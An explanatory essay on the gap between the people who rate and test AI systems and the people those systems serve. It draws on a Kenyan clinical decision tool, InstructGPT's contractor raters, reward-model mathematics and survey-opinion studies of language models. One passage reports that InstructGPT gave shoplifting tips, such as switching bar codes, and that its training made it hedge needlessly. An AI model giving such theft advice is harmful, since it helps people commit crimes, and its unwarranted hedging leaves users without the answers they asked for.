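# When the people who evaluate an AI system differ from the people it serves

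## Who judges an AI system, who uses it and who is affected by it

Developers of AI systems pay people to compare a model's answers, ask outsiders to try to make it fail before release, and run studies in which volunteers or professionals score the finished product. Anyone whose judgment helps to train, test or approve a system is an evaluator. Evaluators stand in for a larger group, the target population, which may be a product's customers, a profession or a country's public. Evaluators often do not belong to the target population. For example, a company in one country may hire evaluators in another. Many systems also affect people who never use them.

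### One tool and the people around it

AI Consult is a program that checks the work of medical staff at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. The staff are mostly clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. As an officer fills in a patient's record, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o, a language model made by the American company OpenAI, and shows a green signal if there is no concern, or a yellow or red one with a comment. The officer can ignore a yellow comment but must acknowledge a red one before going on, and makes every final decision. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, took a four-month-old boy's fever and stuffy nose for a cold until a yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his chest. She heard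 a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

Njeri is the user, the person who operates the system for her own purposes. The boy is an affected third party, because the alert changed his care although he never used the software. Penda is the paying customer, since it licenses GPT-4o from OpenAI, and it is also one of two developers. OpenAI trained the model, and Penda's clinical quality and IT teams built the tool with the supplier of the record software. Penda also wrote the model's instructions, which include a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of what should get each colour.

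People whom Njeri will never meet helped shape and test the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety document that accompanied the model, states that the company aligned it to human preferences after initial training on large collections of data. OpenAI also worked with more than 100 external red teamers, who try to make a system misbehave so that the developer can find and fix the failure. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. Penda's staff then red-teamed AI Consult before clinical officers received it. Later, for the study that Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the quality of care in patient records.

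Several of these people hold more than one role. Penda's quality team specified the tool, attacked it and audited an earlier version. The clinical officers use the tool and also evaluate it. They gave a thumbs up or down to 19,493 of the 155,450 responses they received, and 94.5 percent of those ratings were positive. Roles also overlap at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. According to the system card for its model Claude Opus 4.8, as reproduced by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, workers it reaches through outside platforms help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The same person may therefore both rate answers and attack the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access through Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026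 and generated about 133 million exchanges.

The patients had much less influence. They could refuse the use of their data, and Penda phoned them eight days after a visit to ask whether they felt better, but neither let them say what the tool should flag. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, call such people indirect stakeholders. Their examples include the patients of doctors who take notes with a language model, as well as families, insurers and hospital administrators. Since nobody can consult everyone affected, they advise developers to identify early the people most likely to be harmed and those with the least say in the design.

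### How a choice becomes training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way for people's opinions to shape a language model. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about a child's fever and the model drafts two answers, a short one that explains when to see a doctor and a long one that goes through possible causes. A rater (a person who compares, scores or labels outputs) reads both and picks one.

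The developer collects many such choices. When several raters have judged the same pair, it may first merge their verdicts, for instance by majority vote (Coyne, 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). It then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which output raters would prefer and express that prediction as a score. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person has read most of the answers scored at this stage, and the reward model applies the preferences it learned from the raters to questions they never read.

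The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 percent chance of winning. With a one-point lead, the higher-scoring answer has about a 73 percent chance, and with a two-point lead, about 88 percent. These chances depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them. In training, the developer looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

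*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions. Preferences must be consistent, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A single number must capture everything that matters about an answer, and the difference between two answers' numbers must determine the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. Each choice must also be independent of the other choices and of who the rater is.

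That last assumption matters most when evaluators differ from the people a system serves. In an invented example, 90 percent of one group of raters prefer the short answer about the fever, but only 20 percent of another group do. If the developer hires four raters from the first group for every one from the second, the short answer wins 76 percent of comparisons and scores about 1.15 points higher than the long one. With the proportions reversed, it wins 34 percent and scores about 0.66 points lower. Training then pushes the model towards long answers, although no rater's preference has changed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooled comparisons yield a score that depends on how the developer sampled its raters, and that no neutral "human preference" lies underneath.

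A developer also cannot always identify the different groups of raters afterwards from their choices. An even split looks the same whether every rater is indifferent or two groups hold firm and opposite views. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mix of preferences among raters who differ, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers.

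A recorded choice may also not reflect a preference at all. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists fatigue, instructions and interface design among the influences on human judgments, alongside culture and expertise. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research to argue that some raters have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it, while others form a preference as they answer. They examined pairs of prompts with similar meanings in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and found score differences of 15 points or more in about a fifth of the pairs. Raters can also interpret the same word differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, their ratings may differ even though they want the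 same things from a chatbot. It is therefore worth checking that raters and users understood the question in the same way before attributing a gap between them to different values.

RLHF is now one part of this stage of training, alongside training on example answers and training on tasks with a checkable result, such as mathematics (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Direct preference optimization, the most common method without a separate reward model, still learns from the same pooled choices. Other methods have an AI model compare answers using written principles, which shifts the human judgment to whoever chose the principles.

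### Judgments that enter without training

People can also shape a system without adding to its training data. For example, the results of an audit may determine whether it goes into use. Before Penda built the current AI Consult, its quality team reviewed 100 randomly selected cases from the earlier version and scored each response from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team gave 64 fives, 21 fours and 14 threes, and could not assess the remaining case. These results gave Penda the confidence to continue.

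Testing can also change a design. Early red alerts fired too often over gaps in the patient's history, and Penda relaxed the threshold because clinicians would have had to change how they kept notes too much to satisfy them. Officers' comments later helped stop the tool from asking for tests that the clinics could not perform. Penda made these changes by rewriting GPT-4o's instructions, without retraining the model.

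Red teaming can inform both the testing and the training of an AI system. OpenAI's outside testers worked in four phases from March to June 2024, beginning with 10 people on an early version and ending with 65 on the final candidate models. They explored what the model could do, looked for new risks and tried to break the safeguards. OpenAI built quantitative tests from their findings and in some cases used the findings to generate new data. A failure that no red teamer thinks to look for may therefore go untested and unfixed.

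Rankings and user studies affect later decisions. Ranking sites rank models by which of two answers visitors prefer, and these rankings can influence what a company buys or releases. A user study can persuade a clinic or a ministry to keep a tool. Korom and colleagues compared visits handled by officers with and without AI Consult. According to the physicians' ratings, officers who had it made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors.

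### Four findings that need separate evidence

Most of the physicians who produced those figures were not from Kenya. It is tempting to conclude that the study misjudged what Kenyan patients need, but that conclusion runs together four findings:

- The evaluators are different people from those the system serves.
- The two groups judge differently.
- The system came out differently because of whose judgment went into it.
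- The people it serves are worse off as a result.

A list of participants can show that an AI system's evaluators differ from its users, as it does for AI Consult. The 108 evaluators were all physicians, 79 of them from outside Kenya, whereas the users were clinical officers.

Whether groups judge differently is harder to establish, because both must assess the same thing and differ from each other by more than the members of each group ordinarily differ among themselves. Ordinary disagreement was large here. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The raters also knew that the visits took place in Kenya and what resources the clinics had, which may have narrowed any national difference.

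Whether patients sought care elsewhere is a better sign of a gap between physicians and patients. Where a physician judged the medication inappropriate, 7.9 percent of patients later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3 percent where the physician judged all the medication appropriate. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were responding to whether they got the medicines they felt they needed. That is plausible, but the analysis was done after the fact and nobody asked the patients to rate their prescriptions.

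*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial in which a panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 AI responses that came with red alerts. The panel considered about 92 percent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinical officers using the system had fully followed only 19.5 percent, and the panel thought that 71.6 percent of their decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. Nationality cannot explain this gap, since the panel and the officers all worked in Kenya. Some of the gap may reflect haste, though, rather than a judgment that the advice was wrong.

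To show that different evaluators lead to a different system, someone has to change the evaluators and compare the outputs. The 108 physicians rated visits after they took place, so their opinions cannot have shaped the alerts in those visits. The officers' feedback did affect the tool. Their thumbs-down rate was about 13 percent in the first two weeks, while Penda was still revising the instructions, and later stayed between 4 and 7 percent. The revisions probably helped lower the rate, but the officers were also getting used to the software.

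Only outcomes for the people affected can show whether an AI system helped or harmed them. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. The expert panel gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans of officers who had the tool, but treatment failed for 2.2 percent of their patients, compared with 2.0 percent of the other officers' patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference was compatible with chance. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied. The trial could reliably detect only a halving of failures, so a modest benefit remains possible. Higher scores from well-chosen local experts did not bring a detectable gain for patients. By the same reasoning, a mismatch between evaluators and patients does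 not establish that patients were worse off.

### Samples for accuracy and samples for legitimacy

A developer should choose whom to recruit based on why it wants their judgments. It may want accuracy, for instance to predict which answers users will find helpful or to learn whether a diagnosis is right. It may also want legitimacy, so that the people affected by a system have a say in how it behaves.

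Coyne explains why these aims diverge by distinguishing three roles for raters. In the first, raters extend the designers' own judgment, as they did for OpenAI's early model InstructGPT, so the designers can overrule them freely. In the second, they provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. In the third, they have authority because of whom they represent, so their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer believes they are mistaken.

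AI Consult raises questions of each kind. Experienced physicians should judge whether a missed sign of pneumonia is dangerous, and it would be reasonable to leave everyone else out. If Penda wants to know which alerts officers will read, it should ask officers and give more weight to those who see the most patients. Visits also take longer with the tool. In the study by Korom and colleagues, the median was 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 without. How much longer a sick person should spend at the clinic in return for fewer errors depends partly on what patients value. If patients are to have a say, Coyne's argument supports asking a random, representative group of them, without testing their medical knowledge.

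The same difference affects how a developer treats disagreement. When physicians judging a diagnosis agree closely, that suggests they have found the right answer, so a developer may reasonably train or replace those who disagree. If a developer did the same with a panel of patients, it would remove the disagreement the panel exists to record.

Coyne also distinguishes representativeness from diversity. A representative sample matches the proportions of the population, so a random sample of a hundred patients may include only one person with a rare condition, or none. Such a sample can be fair for a vote but poor for discovering harms. To find harms, a developer may need to recruit people from small groups in numbers far above their share of the population.

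AI models can now do some of the predicting. Korom and colleagues gave the physicians' rating form to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Its history-taking scores were within one point of a physician's 87.0 percent of the time, while two physicians' scores were that close to each other 77.8 percent of the time. The researchers suggest using such models to rate care on a larger scale, with physicians checking a portion of the cases. That is reasonable if the goal is accuracy. But a model that predicted patients' answers just as well would still not give patients a say, and Coyne argues that even a properly drawn panel has authority only if the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions.

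## The contractors whose ratings trained InstructGPT

In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default language model for customers of its API, the service through which other companies build on its models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product. The older GPT-3 had learned only to continue text. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it replied with three more requests for stories. InstructGPT wrote the story.

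About 40 contractors supplied the ratings behind that change. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports how OpenAI chose them, what it told them to look for and where some of them came from.

### From a customer's prompt to a reward

OpenAI found the contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. It kept the team small so that researchers could stay in close touch with the contractors, and the researchers answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

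The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking contained between six and 36 pairwise comparisons, and OpenAI fitted the reward model to these with the Bradley–Terry formula. In the last stage, which used about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored outputs in place of the contractors.

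Customers wrote all the prompts in that last stage and about 80 percent of those used for ranking. They typed them into the Playground, a web page for trying OpenAI's models, where a notice warned that the company might train on what they wrote. More than 96 percent of the collection was in English. A longer version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) adds that these customers did not represent language model users in general, let alone everyone the models affect. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that started with its own employees.

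### Screening for agreement with the researchers

Applicants for the rating work took a test in four parts. They labeled texts as sensitive if the content was likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers measured how often these labels matched their own. The researchers also compared each applicant's rankings of model outputs with their own, and scored the applicant's replies to delicate prompts from 1 to 7. The last part asked which topics or cultural groups the applicant felt able to judge, because OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group and wanted a team that could cover many groups. The soft cutoffs were 75 percent agreement on sensitive texts and on rankings, and 6 out of 7 for the written replies. The researchers made the final choice at their discretion.

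Half of this test measured agreement with OpenAI's staff, so an applicant who sincerely ranked the outputs differently was less likely to get the work. That is reasonable if the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgment, which is how Coyne classifies their role, but it makes their ratings weaker evidence of what anyone else wants.

It isn't clear how much the test narrowed the range of opinion. OpenAI later hired a second set of raters from the same two suppliers without testing them. These raters agreed with one another on 77.3 percent of comparisons, compared with 72.6 percent for the screened raters. If screening had produced a like-minded team, one would expect the screened raters to agree more often, although the two sets may have rated different material. OpenAI's own researchers had agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time in an earlier project on summaries, so to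 meet the 75 percent cutoff, applicants had to agree with the researchers about as often as the researchers had agreed among themselves.

An agreement rate of 72.6 percent can also describe very different teams. Leaving ties aside, raters would reach this rate if they split 84 to 16 on every pair of outputs, or if they were unanimous on 45 percent of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. In the second case, the choice of rater decides the outcome for a large class of prompts. OpenAI had little means of telling these cases apart because, to save money, it usually had only one contractor judge each comparison.

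### What 19 survey answers can support

OpenAI sent its raters a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. Of those who gave a nationality, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. These percentages suggest that 18 people answered the question, which would be four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries, including Albania, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. About three quarters of the 19 were under 35, and none was over 64. Seventeen had a university degree. There were nearly equal numbers of men and women.

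The survey shows that the raters included people of at least ten nationalities and were not all OpenAI insiders. It provides very little evidence about proportions. If the team numbered exactly 40, the nationalities of 22 people are unknown. The share of Filipinos could then be anywhere from 10 to 65 percent, and the share of under-35s anywhere from 35 to 88 percent. Some of the 21 people who did not reply may have been over 64.

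A count of people would also omit how many comparisons each person made, which is what matters for training. One contractor who worked full-time for months could have influenced the reward model more than several who left early. Ouyang and colleagues summarize the group as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia. By nationality, the answers fit that summary only if Bangladesh counts as part of Southeast Asia, which shows how much a few replies affect the results.

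### Guessing what the customer meant

The raters had not written the customers' prompts and could not see where an answer would appear. OpenAI told them to infer what the customer intended and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater with only the text may read it differently from the person who wrote it. The raters marked about 8 percent of the ranking prompts as ambiguous, but that figure excludes any they confidently misread.

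OpenAI tried to correct for some of the differences between raters and customers in its instructions for the final evaluation. It told raters, for instance, not to assume that "football" means the American game. In borderline cases, it told them to ask which output they would rather receive from an assistant helping them with the task. Raters were therefore using their own preferences where the customer's were hardest to determine.

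OpenAI also changed the order of priorities between training and final evaluation. During training, raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluation, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks, because the researchers cared most about those. The researchers had not used this order in training because it would have required them to decide when the model should refuse a request, which they left for later work. The finished system was therefore judged by a different standard from the one its reward model had learned. When the researchers asked InstructGPT how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it suggested targeting quiet corners and switching bar codes. They attribute such answers to the priority on helpfulness.

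New raters would not have fixed that problem, since any contractor who followed the training instructions would have rewarded the helpful answer. The researchers suspect that the instructions also caused InstructGPT's tendency to hedge. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody can accurately predict the result. OpenAI had told raters to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model may have learned this preference. The researchers did not test this by training a second model under different instructions. They count themselves among the people they aligned InstructGPT to, because they wrote the instructions.

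### Two tests with other raters

Raters who followed their instructions perfectly might still have tastes that few other people share. OpenAI ran two tests to see whether the model had merely learned the tastes of its 40 raters.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" tested InstructGPT with a second set of raters, who had not been screened and had produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters. In direct comparisons, raters chose the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time.

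For the second test, the researchers divided the original raters into five groups. They trained a reward model on the choices of four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been left out once. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of choices by raters in the groups they had trained on and 69.6 percent of choices by raters in the group left out. Guessing would score 50 percent. Two raters agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, so the reward models predicted the choices of raters they had trained on about as well as another rater would have.

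These results make it unlikely that InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 came from the quirks of a few individuals. Most people would also plausibly agree on which output is better for much of what customers wanted, such as a summary or a two-paragraph reply.

Neither test can show that the raters judged as users would. In the first, the new raters came from the same two suppliers as the old ones, and in the second, every group came from the same team. If the contractors as a whole differed from OpenAI's customers, the four training groups and the fifth group would share that difference, so the test would not detect it. A test could detect it by holding out an entire population, for example by training on contractors' ratings and testing on ratings from the customers who wrote the prompts.

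Averages over all prompts also hide disagreement on the few where values matter most. Raters classed only 1.1 percent of the training prompts used for ranking as requests for a moral judgment. If the reward model had predicted new raters' choices on those prompts no better than chance, its overall accuracy would have fallen by only about a quarter of a percentage point, well inside the margin of error of 0.9 points. OpenAI accepted most of this at the time, writing that its procedure did not guarantee alignment with any broader group, and that broader groups of users and contested questions needed more study. Later researchers did part of that work by comparing the opinions language models express with the public's survey answers.

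### A reward model that learns the wrong sign

The fever example showed that the mix of raters can decide which answer scores higher. A system can therefore pass the raters' tests and still fail its users, as another invented example shows. Suppose a user wants help declining a relative's request for money. Answer A is a blunt refusal and answer B is a gentle one. One group chooses A 80 percent of the time, and another chooses it 10 percent of the time. The first group makes up 70 percent of the raters but 30 percent of the users.

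The share of each population that chooses A, and the lead in reward that fits it (the logarithm of the odds), are:

Raters: 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.59, so r_A − r_B = ln(0.59 / 0.41) ≈ 0.36

Users: 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.31, so r_A − r_B = ln(0.31 / 0.69) ≈ −0.80

The reward model scores A higher, although more than two thirds of users prefer B. More data from the same raters would not correct this, because even a million comparisons would only give a more precise estimate of A's 0.36 lead. A scores higher whenever the first group makes up more than four sevenths, or about 57 percent, of the people asked. The error therefore arises whenever the first group's share is above that threshold among raters and below it among users, or the reverse, even if the two shares differ by only a few points.

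OpenAI's second test would not reveal the problem here, because a reward model that always predicts A would be right about 59 percent of the time both for the raters it trained on and for new raters from the same pool. For users, it would be right 31 percent of the time.

Training can then turn a preference held by 59 percent of raters into the answer that nearly everyone gets. InstructGPT's objective rewards a high score and subtracts a penalty, with a strength of 0.02, for differing from the model that had learned from the contractors' written answers. A 59 percent preference for A over B corresponds to a score difference of 0.36, so training to the exact optimum of this objective would multiply the odds of producing A rather than B by exp(0.36 / 0.02), which is more than 60 million. Real training stops far short of the optimum, and OpenAI's main version of InstructGPT had a further term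 in its objective, but the effect is in the same direction.

If OpenAI knew the mix of users and which group each rater belonged to, it could count each choice from the first group as 0.43 of a choice and each from the second as 2.33, and recover the users' 31 percent. Even then, giving all users B would match the preference of only 69 percent, whereas giving each group its own favourite would match 87 percent. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* suggests models that can adapt to different groups in this way, or giving a minority's preferences more weight for texts that affect that minority most. The paper also warns that a model adapted to one group may still affect everyone else.

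The size of the problem depends on how many real prompts resemble this one. When both groups prefer the same answer, the mix of the two groups affects only how far that answer leads. OpenAI published no comparison of how raters and customers judged the same outputs, so the published record on InstructGPT shows that the two groups were made up of different people, but not how often they would have chosen differently.

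### The people who rate models now

AI developers have since expanded this work well beyond small teams of generalists, and they increasingly pay professionals to teach models their trades. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) describes how Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, sometimes for hundreds of dollars an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys by October 2026.

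An advertised rate does not show how many people earn it, and the companies that sell this labour have an incentive to emphasize their most eminent experts. Mercor's own totals suggest more modest pay. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), which The Star reprinted from The New York Times, reports that the company pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. Many contractors have few alternatives. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees among those who do the better-paid work, along with employees who do it as a side job.

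凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of Josh Dzieza's feature *You Could Be Next* for The Verge, follows Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist who had lost her content marketing work to AI. On her first project for Mercor, several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask, ideal answers and detailed checklists of what makes an answer good. Developers want these checklists because there is no automatic test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, as there is for computer code. The checklists also extend each evaluator's influence, since a developer can apply one person's checklist to any number of answers.

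Katya's second project was closer to InstructGPT. She assessed conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom appeared to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. She judged how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. As a professional writer, she was well placed to spot bad English, but she had only the transcripts to judge whether the tone suited a learner in Vietnam, who could have answered that better.

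Less specialized rating work continues at much lower pay. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025) reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, including search raters, AI trainers and people who evaluate language models. The union, part of the American union CWA, published it with the advocacy group TechEquity. The workers' median pay was $15 an hour. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 52 percent were women and 80 percent were White, and 34 percent of respondents reported a disability. Several valued the work because they could do it from home.

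The union campaigns for these workers and found its respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with grievances. Its figures are also inconsistent in places, with the share working as independent contractors given as both 23 and 19 percent. The survey is good evidence that a number of American raters are low-paid, but it is not a reliable guide to the whole workforce. CWA concedes that there is too little public data to establish the workforce's size.

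Kenya supplies many data workers too. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that nearly everyone he spoke to in Nairobi had labelled data or moderated content, or knew someone who had. One of them, Michael Geoffrey Asia, spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame, then worked a second job posing as an AI companion for lonely people whom he believed to be American. Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay in a trade where many earn a few dollars a day, so he too has an interest in how the public sees the work. His account is first-hand evidence of working conditions, but describing what happens in a video takes different judgment from choosing between two chatbot answers, and we cannot tell from the number of Kenyan labellers how many Kenyans influence a chatbot's preferences.

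Developers now publish less about their raters than OpenAI did in 2022. Neither OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4o nor Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.8 includes anything like the breakdown of nationality, age and education that 19 contractors provided for InstructGPT. The workers may know just as little about the developers. Mercor's managers called the developer on Katya's first project "the client" and never told her whose model she was training or what it was for.

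### The people who use ChatGPT

InstructGPT's customers were mostly developers and companies. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022 and trained by similar methods, serves a far larger public. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI staff and the Harvard economist David Deming, reported about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's adults. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in total.

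The 2025 study drew on account records and automated sorting of messages from consumer accounts. Nearly half of adults' messages came from people under 26. Early users were mostly men, but by mid-2025 slightly more than half of the users with recognizably male or female first names had female ones. Use was growing fastest in low- and middle-income countries, and more than 70 percent of messages were unrelated to paid work. OpenAI was describing its own product and has an interest in showing that it appeals widely, but nobody else holds the records.

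The few InstructGPT raters who answered the survey resemble this public in age and sex more than one might expect, since most were young and about half were women. They differ more clearly in language, because the contractors rated almost only English text. The newer professional raters resemble the public less, but for many questions that is an advantage. A civil rights attorney should be better than a typical user at judging whether advice about a discrimination claim is correct. The attorney has no such advantage when a 20-year-old asks how to tell her parents that she is leaving university, and far more of ChatGPT's traffic is personal than professional. To repeat the calculation about answers A and B for personal questions like hers, an outsider would need to know the mix of users, which OpenAI has published in outline, as well as the mix of raters and how each group chooses.

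## Whose survey answers language models reproduce

Outsiders could ask OpenAI's finished models questions that the public had already answered, even though they could not rerun the training. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions to nine language models from OpenAI and its competitor AI21 Labs. The questions came from polls by Pew Research, an American survey organization, and covered subjects from guns to personal relationships. Pew's records supplied the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats, widowed people and those with high incomes. The researchers named the collection OpinionQA.

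### How OpinionQA measures agreement

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next word or letter. The researchers showed each model a question with lettered options and read off the probabilities of A, B, C and so on. They scaled these probabilities to add up to one, which makes them comparable to the percentages in a poll. They left out the option of refusing to answer and compared refusals separately.

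Most of the options form a scale, for instance from "a great deal" to "not at all", so a near miss should cost less than an answer at the opposite end. The Wasserstein distance (WD) allows for this. It is the least amount of shifting that turns one set of percentages into the other, where moving everybody by one option counts as 1. With N options it can't exceed N − 1. Agreement is the average, over all questions, of

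1 − WD / (N − 1)

and lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose 50 percent of people choose A, 30 percent B, 10 percent C and 10 percent D, while a model gives these options 0, 20, 30 and 50 percent. The distance is the sum of the gaps between the running totals. The totals are 0.5 for people and 0 for the model after A; 0.8 and 0.2 after B; and 0.9 and 0.5 after C. The gaps of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 add up to 1.5, so agreement is 1 − 1.5/3 = 0.5.

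Santurkar and colleagues advise developers not to train for a high score. A model that matched a group perfectly would also reproduce the group's prejudices, and no model could match both Democrats and Republicans on guns.

### The shift in OpenAI's early models

All nine models were a poor match for the American public. Each of the 60 groups agreed with the public as a whole more closely than any model did. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ from each other on climate change.

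The comparison that attracted the most attention was between base models, which had only learned to continue text from the internet, and models that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback. The table gives scores for davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-003, a relative of InstructGPT trained with RLHF.

| Survey respondents | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
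| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Text-davinci-003 agreed less than davinci with every group in the table, including liberals, but its agreement fell furthest with conservatives and people on low incomes. People often summarize this result by saying that human feedback moved the models towards liberal, educated and wealthy Americans, which is true only of how the groups rank. On a four-option question, text-davinci-003's score of 0.661 with very conservative respondents corresponds to an average distance of about one option.

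The shift wasn't uniform. On religion, text-davinci-003's answers were closest to those of conservatives, and AI21's model trained with human feedback still resembled the base models. All nine models poorly matched the answers of people over 65, Mormons, widowed people and people who often attend religious services.

Text-davinci-003 also concentrated its answers on a single option far more than any population did. On most questions it gave one option a probability above 99 percent. It did this for approval of Joe Biden, on whom real Democrats were divided. This concentration alone lowers its agreement score. In the worked example, a model that put all its probability on A, the public's favourite, would score 0.73, while one that gave each option 25 percent would score 0.77. Some of the fall in agreement may therefore come from concentrated answers rather than different opinions.

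### Whether the raters caused it

OpenAI's tuned models best matched groups that resemble the InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey, most of whom were young and had degrees. In a footnote, Santurkar and colleagues decline to conclude that the contractors passed on their opinions, because OpenAI has not disclosed the data or the raters behind its commercial models.

Another reason for doubt is that OpenAI did not report its contractors' politics or incomes, so nobody can check the match on those traits, where the shift was most striking. A lack of older raters also cannot be the main reason models match older people badly, because the base models had the same problem and were trained without raters.

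The multiple-choice format may have produced part of the pattern. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. Every model's choices depended heavily on the letters labelling the options, and the smaller models strongly favoured "A". When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the base models' answers were spread almost perfectly evenly, whatever the question. Tuned models varied more, but their answers were still closer to an even spread than to the census. GPT-4 was the most similar to the population, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

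Comparisons between groups are distorted when some groups' answers are more evenly spread than others'. In the worked example, a model that spreads its answers evenly scores 0.77 with the public. The same model would score 0.93 with a group that splits 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, although it favors no answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in Pew's polls. Low-income, moderate, Protestant and Catholic respondents gave the most evenly spread answers in their categories, and these were the groups that the base models had seemed to represent best. People over 65 and widowed people gave the least evenly spread answers. The rankings therefore depended more on how each group's answers were spread than on differences between the models.

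This account is convincing for the base models but less so for text-davinci-003, whose answers were far from evenly spread across the options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the liberal shift could also be an artefact of how the options were lettered and ordered, but Santurkar and colleagues report that their results held when they shuffled the options. The size of the order effect varies between models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the options moved the average answer of a 3.5-billion-parameter model by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

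Better evidence on political leaning comes from studies that vary the wording or let models answer freely. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites. They gave the models each statement in 72 versions, some negated or reversed, so that a habit of agreeing would cancel out. The models still tended to favour a larger welfare state, environmental protection and a liberal society, which letter bias cannot explain.

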